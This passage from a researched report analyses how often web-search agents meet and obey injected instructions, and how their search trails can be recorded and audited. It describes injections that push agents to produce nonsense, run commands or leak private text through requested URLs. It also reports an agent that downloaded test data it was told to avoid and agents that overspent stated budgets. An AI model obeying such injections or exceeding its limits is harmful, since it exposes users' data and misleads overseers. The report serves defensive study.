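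With these values, someone who runs a single 200-page search has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a successful attack and could reasonably ignore it. A company that runs 10,000 such searches has an 86% chance of at least one. The attacks that matter to the company may therefore be too rare for any of its users to notice a pattern.

An agent can read text from many more pages than it opens, because search results usually include an extract from each page. In the chat histories that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's queries returned about 43 links per prompt. But 43 extracts are less dangerous than 43 full pages, because an extract may leave out an attacker's instruction.

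### How many pages contain instructions for AI

Khodayari and colleagues measured something close to *p*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, found 27,860 matches, and checked them in groups and by hand. More than half were not injections. Many pages that contain such phrases are tutorials or articles about the attack.

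That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million, roughly a twelfth of the 1 in 10,000 assumed above. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections, so a defence that treats only comments and ads as untrusted would miss most of them.

To study what these instructions were meant to do, the team added 2,046 pages found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Some pages appear in more than one row of the table.

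| Apparent aim | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 10 | 10 |

These pages are mainly aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk, and most aren't meant to harm the person using an agent. Many of their owners want to protect their own material. A user's agent can still read one and give a spoiled answer. A small part of the first group, 141 pages, is more dangerous because it contains instructions to run commands, some of them destructive.

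Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026, after searching Common Crawl for known phrases, sorting the matches with its Gemini model and having people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to shape AI summaries, promotion and efforts to keep AI away. At least one site tried to waste the time and computing power of any AI that visited, which would raise the developer's bill. Attempts at theft or destruction were few and mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners.

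Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from. By comparison, an agent that reads 200 pages instead of 20 increases its exposure tenfold at once.

The two scans probably miss many of the same attacks. Both searched for known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. An attacker could also show the instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a page without them. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum.

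Even that minimum is too high for some agents. About 45% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample were in headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. An agent whose fetch tool passes on only the page's text never reads those injections.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 different injections from their collection. They gave each model the pages containing the injections and asked for a summary. When the models received plain text, they followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time. The rate was 8.0% for small open models and between 2.4% and 3.4% for the other groups.

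When the model received the page with its underlying code, the rate fell to 1.1%. Some of that drop is misleading, because a fifth of these attempts failed, mostly when the page was too long for the model. But a shorter format that kept the page's structure also had a rate of 1.1%, with few failures. The structure probably helped because most of the injections were hidden from human visitors, and plain text removes the signs that they were hidden.

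Plain text also costs less to read because it uses fewer tokens, so a developer who strips pages down to save money may make the agent easier to attack. Cheap search could add to the risk too, because the increase in searching should be largest with small models, which were the easiest to fool in these tests.

The tests covered one page and one summary at a time. They didn't examine whether an agent that followed an injection would then misuse its tools.

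The main source for more recent models is the system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Few developers report how often prompt injection succeeds. VentureBeat compared developers' reporting in June 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for four settings and showed how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through the model's links to other services, and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models.

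All the figures in the table are therefore for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, another VentureBeat article and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security firm Gray Swan designed the tests in the rows labelled with its name.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
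|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
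| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5, whose system card dates from July 2026, also resisted every attack in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios.

The rates for older models are high partly because they count many attempts. The 63% for Opus 4.5 is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, while a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. An agent that reads one hostile page once is much closer to the single-attempt case.

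Test attackers are also far more capable than most of the people who put injections on web pages. In a browser test that Anthropic ran on older models, an automated attacker combined methods already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Only 8.0% of its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, and extra safeguards around the model cut that to 1.4%. A high rate may come from testing a model without such safeguards when its developer always sold it with them.

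Newer models seem better at resisting the attacks. The clearest comparison is the general Gray Swan test, where the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 with the same number of attempts. These rates are from July, and Anthropic has since released other models. In September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection.

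A model can still be vulnerable after a test finds a 0% attack success rate. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Real attackers also look for attacks that the test left out. wunderwuzzi's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample against a product for which an outside test commissioned by Anthropic had found 0%. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested.

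### Measured values in the formula

Opus 5's 2.0% covers up to 15 attempts, so the average rate for one attempt is at most 2.0%. It is at least 0.13%, because 15 attempts at a lower rate couldn't add up to 2.0%. The table below uses 2.0% as a cautious estimate and shows the expected number of successful attacks in a million runs.

| Pages and model | Hostile pages per million | Success rate | 20 pages per run | 200 pages per run |
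|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 100 | 1% | 20 | 200 |
| All injections, small open models | 8 | 8.0% | 13 | 129 |
| All injections, average of 13 models | 8 | 3.9% | 6 | 63 |
| All injections, Opus 5 | 8 | 2.0% | 3 | 32 |
| Promotion only, average of 13 models | 1 | 3.9% | 0.8 | 8 |
| Data theft only, average of 13 models | 0.008 | 3.9% | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The last two rows are slightly too high, since they include pages found through Censys and Shodan but divide by the Common Crawl total.

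On these figures, reading ten times as many pages brings ten times as many successful attacks, but the starting rate is very low. Most of the successful attacks would produce a garbled or oddly worded answer. With an average model, one data theft would succeed in about 15 million runs of 200 pages each. That is reassuring, but it covers only the explicit injections that researchers have already found on the web, and it assumes that agents read pages at random, which they don't.

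### Attackers choose their readers

Someone who wants agents to recommend a particular hotel in Lisbon will write a page for searches about Lisbon hotels, and gains nothing from agents that look up Claude Shannon's birthday. So *p* could be far below 8 per million for most queries, while for a few, an agent might be almost certain to come across a hostile page.

The attacker's page must first appear in the search results. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *SearchInject*, using a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each of 300 queries, they made four kinds of hostile page designed to rank well. Three simple search methods put the hostile page among the top ten results in 94%, 92% and 85% of cases.

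Attackers would have a much harder time on the open web, where a page competes with far more than 5,183 others. Commercial search services can also use a publisher's reputation and links from other sites, which this collection didn't include. The experiment is better evidence that attackers can manipulate a simple search engine than that they can reach the top of a commercial one's results.

If an attacker does manage it, the number of searches matters less. Suppose a hostile page has a 94% chance of appearing in the first set of results and a 2% chance of success once the agent reads it. The first search then has a 1.9% risk, nearly 600 times the risk the formula gives for Opus 5 reading 200 random pages. Searching again with a similar query adds little risk, since the agent has probably already seen the page.

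Extra searches add more risk of attack when they cover new subjects. An agent that rewords one question 20 times stays in roughly the same part of the web, while an agent that looks up 20 suppliers has 20 chances to reach a subject that an attacker has targeted. By this reasoning, the number of different subjects would be a better guide to risk than the number of searches.

The risk also varies with a site's subject and popularity. Khodayari and colleagues found relatively high rates of injection on sites about jobs, shopping, web hosting and phone services, and lower rates on banking and air travel sites. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular sites than among the rest, and highest among sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. If an agent starts with well-known sites and turns to obscure ones as it keeps searching, its later pages will be riskier than its first. The formula,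 which uses the same *p* for every page, would then underestimate the risk of a long search.

An agent can also read a hostile page without obeying it. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues gave hostile pages to two small models, using two versions of the prompt, in 416 attempts. They confirmed no successful attacks, and 16 cases were unclear. The models only had to judge whether a scientific claim was right and give a short explanation, so the test gave them few ways to do damage. Still, counting only how often the pages reached the models would have made a successful attack look almost certain.

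### Hostile pages come in clusters

The 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl sample belong to only 285 hosts, and one kind of injection appears on 1,463 pages at two hosts. Reading more pages therefore exposes an agent to these injections only if it visits an affected host, where ten pages may all contain the same instruction.

Reading the same instruction ten times probably isn't ten times as dangerous as reading it once. With the earlier illustrative values, each 200-page run might consist of ten pages from each of 20 sites. If every page on a hostile site has the same instruction, and the model either always obeys it or never does, reading ten of those pages is no riskier than reading one. A million runs would then produce about 20 successful attacks instead of 200.

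The tests on Opus 4.5 show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some test scenarios are probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, and repeated attempts don't help much with the hard ones.

This correction matters mainly for agents that read many pages on the same site. At 8 hostile pages per million, an agent that reads 200 unrelated pages has about a 0.16% chance of reading even one hostile page, so it will almost never read several.

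None of the studies reviewed here measured how attack success changes with the number of searches, so the claim that risk grows with searching rests on the arithmetic. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come closest, but they count attacks that are certain to reach the model. Zhou and colleagues measured what hostile content a single search lets in, and Khodayari and colleagues tested one page at a time. A direct test would give agents the same tasks with different search limits, in a collection with a known share of hostile pages, and count separately how often they read a hostile page and how often they obeyed it.

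### What a successful attack can do

The formula counts successful attacks, not how much harm they do. A successful attack on an agent that can only write a summary may produce a bad summary. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can also fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who gains influence over it can exploit all of these abilities.

Permissions can therefore matter more than the number of pages. If a developer lets a research agent read ten times as many pages but removes its access to email, the formula gives ten times as many successful attacks, but none of them can send an email. If the developer instead keeps the page count the same and connects the agent to a company's payment system, the risk rises but the formula shows no increase.

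Some harm may also appear long after the search. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a document from a routine search can corrupt these notes and influence an unrelated task weeks later. One hostile page could affect many later runs, even ones that involve no search. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests attacks that persist this way, so published success rates don't include them.

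### What each search sends out

An agent that can only search and read still sends information to other people, even when no one attacks it. The search service receives each query, and the server that hosts a page receives the address the agent requests.

Suppose a company asks an agent whether anyone has already patented its unannounced design. The agent has to describe the design in its queries. One query may reveal little, but fifty on the same subject could show the search service what the company is planning. The more the agent searches, the more of the user's business it discloses, even if it never reads a hostile page.

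Cheap search also affects who learns about an agent's searches. A developer who switches sellers to save money sends the queries to a different company, and one who buys through a reseller such as Cloudflare involves a second company. Brave's pay-per-search scheme records each payment on a public blockchain, so anyone who knows which wallet an agent uses could see when and how often it searches, even without seeing the queries.

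An attacker can try to make the disclosure worse by placing instructions on a page. Willison warned that such an instruction can lead an agent to put private text into a web address it requests. An agent without access to email can therefore still leak private text if it can request any address. Search queries can carry private text too, but the attacker would also need a way to see them at the search service.

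Khodayari and colleagues found 41 pages containing 598 instructions designed to make an AI reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address. The instructions were apparently meant to detect AI visitors, and the resulting request might contain nothing private. But an agent that obeys lets a stranger choose where it sends a request, which someone trying to steal data would also need. Such pages made up at most one in 29 million of the addresses in the study. Agents disclose information much more often through ordinary queries, including questions the model could have answered without searching.

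## Can anyone check what an agent searched and read?

A person can use an agent's retrieval trail to check how the agent reached its answer. The trail includes the same queries that reveal a company's plans to a search service.

### What the trail has to hold

Suppose someone asks an agent about a swimming pool on Alder Street. The agent replies that the pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays, a swim costs £6, children under five swim free, and it is the cheapest pool in the city. A swim actually costs £7. The table lists some ways an answer like this can go wrong and the record that would expose each one.

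| Record | Error that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|
| Each query | The agent searched for a pool with the same name in another town |
| The time of each search and fetch | The agent reused results from months ago, before the price went up |
| The results shown | A page with the right price was in the list, and the agent ignored it |
| The pages fetched | The agent took the price from a short extract and never opened the page |
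| A copy of each page | The page gave £7 and the agent misread it, but the page has since changed |
| A link from each claim to its passage | The agent cited a page about children's swimming that doesn't mention free entry |

A web address can't replace a saved copy of the page, because the page may change. If it showed £6 when the agent read it and shows £7 now, someone who follows the link will take a correct report of £6 for a misreading and approve an incorrect report of £7.

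Amani and colleagues had this problem with their donated chat histories, which list the addresses of pages but not their text, so the team had to download the text later. Of the 159,580 search results that ChatGPT cited, 86% still loaded, though some of those pages may have changed. The team couldn't verify another 10%, for reasons such as timeouts or sites that block automated visitors. A further 1.6% no longer existed but had a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

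The remaining 2% were missing from both the web and the archive. Amani and colleagues label these addresses "hallucinated", meaning the model probably made them up. But all 3,190 had appeared in ChatGPT's search results, so it seems more likely that most of these pages disappeared before the archive copied them. Without the list of results, nobody could tell whether a missing page had once existed or the model had invented its address.

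The copy should contain the full text of the page as the agent received it, since a website can show an AI visitor something different from what a person sees. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time for each source. That is enough to check a quotation, but an excerpt can leave out the next sentence, such as a notice that prices go up in April. Storing the full text takes little space. At 2,500 tokens a page, 400 pages take up roughly 4.5 megabytes, about as much as one photograph.

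A record of downloads can expose errors that readers of the answer would not suspect. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that built a model to predict how mutations affect proteins. The team had told it to avoid the test data. An auditing agent later traced some of the model's inputs to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. Without the audit, a high test score would have looked like good research. Because the system saves its state at every step, the team could return to the end of round five, block the download and run the later rounds again.

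Some research systems divide the work among several agents, so the notes the agents pass to one another must also be recorded. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares the process to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as each player repeats it. The paper examined three open-source systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q, and traced citation errors to the agents that introduced them, which couldn't have been done from the final reports alone. Agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes, while most of the others made many. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the coordinating agent. Fixes based on this diagnosis raised the share of claims with proper citations by 5 percentage points.

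### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Amani and colleagues split chatbots' answers into single claims and had a model check each one against the pages the search returned. The citation placed right after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the platform. A citation elsewhere in the answer supported many of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of the pages.

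Someone who checks only the citations would therefore mistake many supported claims for inventions. The next table shows why the difference matters by giving the average factuality score, from 1 to 5, of claims in the donated chats. Users of each platform asked different questions, so the scores are better for comparing kinds of support than for comparing platforms.

| Platform | Citation right after the claim | Another citation in the answer | Uncited search result | No support found |
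|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Claims supported by uncited pages were nearly as accurate as claims with citations. The agent had usually found good evidence but not cited it, and a list of results is enough to fix that. Claims with no support were the least accurate on every platform, although the difference for Claude could be due to chance. Some of these claims may have been supported by pages that changed after the agent wrote the answer but before the team downloaded them.

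Judging whether a page supports a claim is also difficult. Three people judged 30 examples for the study, and any two of them agreed 78% of the time. Most of the claims were supported, so the judges would often have agreed even by guessing, and a statistic that corrects for this puts their agreement only slightly above chance. The checking model matched the majority verdict in 93% of cases, but that verdict may not be very reliable.

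A working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of the pages were on the right topic, but only 47.7% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest among the frontier models, at 38.9%. A reader who only clicks on a few links and glances at the headlines is unlikely to notice when a page doesn't support the claim.

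These scores come from a strict test, in which a citation failed if its page contradicted the claim, left it out or was unclear. When a model put one citation at the end of a passage, the test also counted it as the source for the passage's earlier uncited sentences. The study drew on 130 questions, but each model may have answered only 30, because the success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth.

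Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same collection, so the questions alone probably don't explain the gap. The models and the grading also differed. Between about one in sixteen and more than half of citations fail, depending on the system and the test, so a user has to measure the rate for a new agent.

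### Four measures, applied to a swimming pool

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easy an answer is to check:

- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim. A checker scores the support from 0 to 1, and the citation passes if it scores above a threshold that depends on the field.
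- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts among the sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given the trail and the sources.

Suppose the answer about the Alder Street pool came with the sources below. The agent cited the council's page for the opening time, and that page also gives the current price of £7.

| Claim | Source | Does it support the claim? | Minutes to check |
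|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays | Council page | Yes | 1 |
| A swim costs £6 | Newspaper article from 2024 | Yes | 2 |
| Under-fives swim free | Page about swimming lessons | No | 5 |
| Cheapest pool in the city | None | – | 12 |

Three of the four claims have a source, so coverage is 75%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so soundness is 67%. The council and the newspaper give different prices and the answer doesn't mention the discrepancy, so contradiction transparency is zero. The checks take 20 minutes, an average of five minutes per claim. The last claim takes more than half of that time, because the checker has to look up the price of every other pool in the city.

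Rasheed and colleagues' test is that checking an answer should take far less effort than producing it. This answer fails because a two-minute phone call to the pool would settle most of it.

The wrong price passes the soundness test because the newspaper did print £6. Soundness measures whether a source backs a claim, and a source can be out of date. The contradiction measure catches the mistake only because the agent also retrieved the council's page. If it had found only the newspaper article, it would have had no contradiction to report, so an agent judged by this measure alone could look better by searching less.

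An agent could also improve its scores by leaving information out of its answer. If it had given only the opening time, coverage and soundness would both have been 100%, but the user still wouldn't have known what to pay. The measures can supplement a test of whether the answer is correct and complete, but they can't replace it.

Critics object that keeping such detailed records costs too much. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automatic checks on a structured record take milliseconds per claim, and they cite systems in which structured memory made agents cheaper or more capable. That is some evidence that the records are affordable, but it doesn't show how much time they would save a human checker. The paper illustrates its measures with a made-up example, so how real agents would score is still unknown.

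### Automated auditors

If people don't have time to read the records, another agent might do it. Queen and colleagues tested how much an agent's ability to do this depends on how the records are organised. Three research agents analysed the same data on stars whose brightness varies. The team took 50 claims from each agent's final report and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, changing a sample size or deleting a warning. They did this five times for each agent, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditing agent then read the claims and the research records and marked each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

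The three systems left very different records. DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system, saves a file for every request its agents make, with a readable summary, and groups the files by round of work. It also stores the version of the code for each step. Kosmos, a commercial research agent, supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and outputs. The third system, an ordinary coding agent, left one large folder of logs, code, data and figures.

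Queen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of altered claims the auditor caught with the share of its accusations that were correct. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly accuses one honest claim scores 0.96. With DiscoveryAgent's records, the strongest auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 0.965. It scored lower with the other two sets of records, and the gap was larger for weaker auditors.

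When the auditor had only the report, its score for DiscoveryAgent's claims fell to 0.268, and it scored 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims as altered would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged few claims, which is sensible without evidence, and missed most of the altered ones.

Audits missed some errors because the evidence was poorly organised. Kosmos's report had been altered to give the share of stars with measurements in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the obvious summary only pointed to another file that held the right number. In the coding agent's report, the team had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was in the folder but spread over several experiments.

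The team that built DiscoveryAgent also designed the test. The three agents' reports contained different claims, some easier to check than others, so Queen and colleagues had other models rate the difficulty of each alteration without telling them which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after they adjusted for difficulty. The test also treats the original claims as true. An auditor that compares a report with its records can catch a misreported result, but it may approve a wrong result if the report matches the records.

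These records mostly covered data analysis. A record of web searches and pages read would be harder to audit in at least one way, because an auditor that reads the stored pages also reads any instructions attackers planted in them.

A small study with people had less encouraging results. The team inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find errors in it. Four of them had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full records and an auditing agent to question.

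| Average per person | Paper and code | With records and auditing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The second group found 14 times as many of the inserted errors as the first, but still missed about 90% of them. The study also can't separate the value of the records from the value of the AI, because the first group had no records and wasn't allowed to use any AI tools. Each group had four people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

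### Forty searches, 400 results

Forty searches that return ten results each leave 400 results to inspect. Skimming each title and extract for 20 seconds takes a little over two hours. The full pages, at 2,500 tokens each, total about 750,000 words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checking every pair of results for contradictions would take even longer, because 400 results form 79,800 pairs.

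Checking the claims in the answer is a smaller job, and a random sample makes it smaller. If 5% of the claims in a long report are unsupported, the chance that 30 random checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> = 0.79

or about 79%. To raise it to 95%, the checker needs 59 claims. The time this takes depends on the trail. At the swimming pool's rate of five minutes per claim, 30 checks take two and a half hours. If each claim comes with a link to the right passage and a check takes one minute, they take half an hour.

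Checking a sample of a report's claims will usually find only some of the unsupported ones. In a report with 200 claims, a 5% error rate means ten unsupported claims, and a sample of 30 will contain one or two of them on average. Even if all 30 pass, the report's true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

At the rates Amani and colleagues found, a checker would almost always find an unsupported claim. If 15% of claims lack support, checking 30 gives a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, so it is more useful to estimate how many there are. Six failures in 30 suggest a rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. That range is narrow enough to justify rejecting a report but too wide for ranking two agents.

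Random checks are also a poor way to find a single important error. If one false claim among 200 would change a decision, 30 random checks have a 15% chance of including it. A sensible checker starts with the claims the decision depends on, then samples the rest.

### Who keeps the records

Checking what an agent searched and read requires a record of it. The developer's harness handles every query and page, so the developer is best placed to store them. Other companies see parts of the process, and their rules differ.

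Searches that a developer buys through Cloudflare appear in the logs of the developer's own Cloudflare account. The three companies that run those searches, Ceramic, Exa and Linkup, all support zero data retention for requests made this way. *Zero Data Retention across Exa Search Products* (Bryk, 2025) defines this as never storing the user's queries, either in the main service or with any subcontractor that processes them. A company that supports zero data retention may not have it switched on. Linkup, for example, switches it on for its own customers only when they ask.

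Brave keeps query logs for up to 90 days, according to its privacy notice of November 2026. It uses them for billing, fixing problems and preventing abuse, and large customers can ask it to keep none. The logs show which customer's account sent a query, but Brave says it cannot identify the person behind it. An investigator would still need the developer's records to learn which user or agent sent the query.

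When a customer uses Brave's pay-per-search scheme, Brave deletes the query within 90 days, but the record of the payment stays on the blockchain permanently. Years later, probably nobody could find out what the search was for.

Contracts can also prevent a developer from keeping a full record of what its agent searched and read. In 2025, Brave let customers retain any part of its search results only if they had a plan with storage rights. Brave may have changed these terms since, but a developer who wants to save what its agent saw should read the seller's terms first.

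Users can sometimes get part of the record of what an agent searched and read by requesting their data from the company, as the participants in Amani and colleagues' study did. The contents vary by company. DeepSeek's exports, for instance, leave out the queries its model sent.

There is a strong privacy case for deleting logs, because a log keeps whatever the queries disclosed and someone could steal it or demand it. Brave also advertises zero retention as a way for customers to simplify their legal obligations and reduce their liability, which is a fair point even though Brave sells the service.

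Investigators need search logs to be kept longer. If someone notices after four months that a hostile page has corrupted an agent's saved notes, Brave will have deleted its logs, and a seller with zero retention will never have kept any. The pages the agent read may also have changed.

The two needs conflict less if the developer keeps the search records and the search company deletes its copy. The developer already has the user's question and the agent's answer, so storing the records doesn't reveal the searches to another company. Cloudflare's arrangement makes this possible, although Cloudflare then handles the logs. A developer could also delete full pages after some months and keep the passages behind each claim for longer. This would protect some privacy but would lose the pages the agent ignored.

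This arrangement is weak because a developer under investigation would hold the only evidence. When an agent finishes, the developer could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of its trail, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The outside body would learn nothing about the searches, but it could later detect any changes. A fingerprint can't restore a deleted trail, so a rule about how long to keep the records would still be necessary.

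### More evidence or more to read?

*W&D* (2026) gives an example of extra searching that produced better evidence. Two agents were asked what share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to the United Nations. One sent several queries at once, compared figures from several sources and chose an official UN report. The other sent one query at a time, relied on an unofficial database and got the answer wrong. The researchers found the reason by reading the agents' records by hand, which is practical for one question with one answer.

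Citations look much less reliable in long reports. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls and measured the share of citations whose page supported the claim.

| Model | Limit of 2 calls | Limit of 150 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 58% |

At every limit, more than 92% of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so the reports would have looked equally well sourced. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as they collect more material. Two models are a small sample, and the difference between them suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model.

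The percentage of supported claims can fall even as their number rises, because an agent that can search more may write a longer report with more difficult claims. If a report grew from 10 claims to 100 and the supported share fell from 79% to 17%, the number of supported claims would rise from about 8 to 17. But the number of unsupported claims would rise from about 2 to 83, and the reader would have to work out which were which.

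How much work extra searching creates for an overseer depends on what they are checking. The time it takes to check whether claims are supported is proportional to the number of claims, and if each claim links to its supporting passage, it hardly matters whether the agent ran four searches or 40. But to find what the agent left out, such as a better source or a contradiction, the overseer has to go through all the results, which takes longer with every search.

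Auditing what an agent read can cost far more than the agent's searches. At Ceramic's price of $0.25 per 1,000 searches, 40 searches cost one cent. An automated auditor that read all 400 pages would process about a million tokens, which would cost $2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, or 200 times as much as the searches. If each claim linked to a 300-token passage of evidence, the auditor could check a sample of 30 claims by reading 9,000 tokens, for just under two cents.

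## What can limit searching when price does not?

When 40 searches cost one cent, a spending limit does little to reduce searching. A developer who wants fewer searches, shorter records or less exposure to hostile text has to set another kind of limit.

| Limit | Needless calls | Hostile text | Records to check | What the answer may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on searches | Fewer | Less | Shorter | Evidence the agent hadn't reached |
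| Predictor of need | Fewer, if it predicts well | Less, if searches fall | Shorter, if searches fall | Facts the model only seemed to know |
| Prompt that allows abstention | Fewer on unanswerable questions | Less, if searches fall | Shorter, if searches fall | Some right answers |
| Screening of pages | No change | Less | Adds a list of withheld pages | Harmless pages |
| List of permitted sites | Little change | Less | Fewer sources to judge | Anything published elsewhere |
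| Stored copies of pages | Little change | Depends on the collection | Easier to check | Recent changes |
| Separate reading and acting | No change | No change, but it can do less | Adds messages between the parts | Leads the agent can't follow |

### Stated and enforced budgets

Agents often overspend a budget that exists only in their instructions. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 765 tasks. For each task, an agent had a total budget of 50 units and chose among 20 online services that cost between 5 and 50 units per call. The tasks covered many kinds of service, so the results are better evidence about budgets than about web search.

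| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices given | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Software rejects steps that would overspend | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| Software also projects future spending | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

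Enforcement makes it impossible to go over budget, so the 100% figures are expected. Part of the rise in solved tasks comes from the scoring rule, which gives no credit to over-budget runs. But only about 46% of the runs in which GPT-4.1 mini kept to a stated budget succeeded, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole rise.

The method in the last row, INTENT, checks each call before it runs. A separate model simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked. It also estimates the chance that each call will return what the agent needs, and INTENT divides the call's price by that chance. A call that costs 10 units and works half the time counts as 20, because the agent will need two attempts on average. If the projected total is too high for the remaining budget, the software blocks the call and shows the agent the projection so it can look for a cheaper plan. Because of this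 checking, INTENT used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no price information.

When search is nearly free, INTENT would approve almost any search, because a tiny price divided by a reasonable chance of success is still tiny. The harness therefore has to count calls or tokens instead of money.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, enforced limits of that kind. Their agents could search or open a page, and each of the two tools had its own limit. Some agents also had a Budget Tracker, which told them after every result how many calls they had used and how many remained. To compare the runs, the team added up everything a question cost:

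total cost = cost of tokens + Σ *c<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>*

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of calls to tool *i* and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the price of one call, which the team set at a tenth of a cent for both tools. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that need persistent browsing.

| Limit per tool | Budget Tracker | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
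|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

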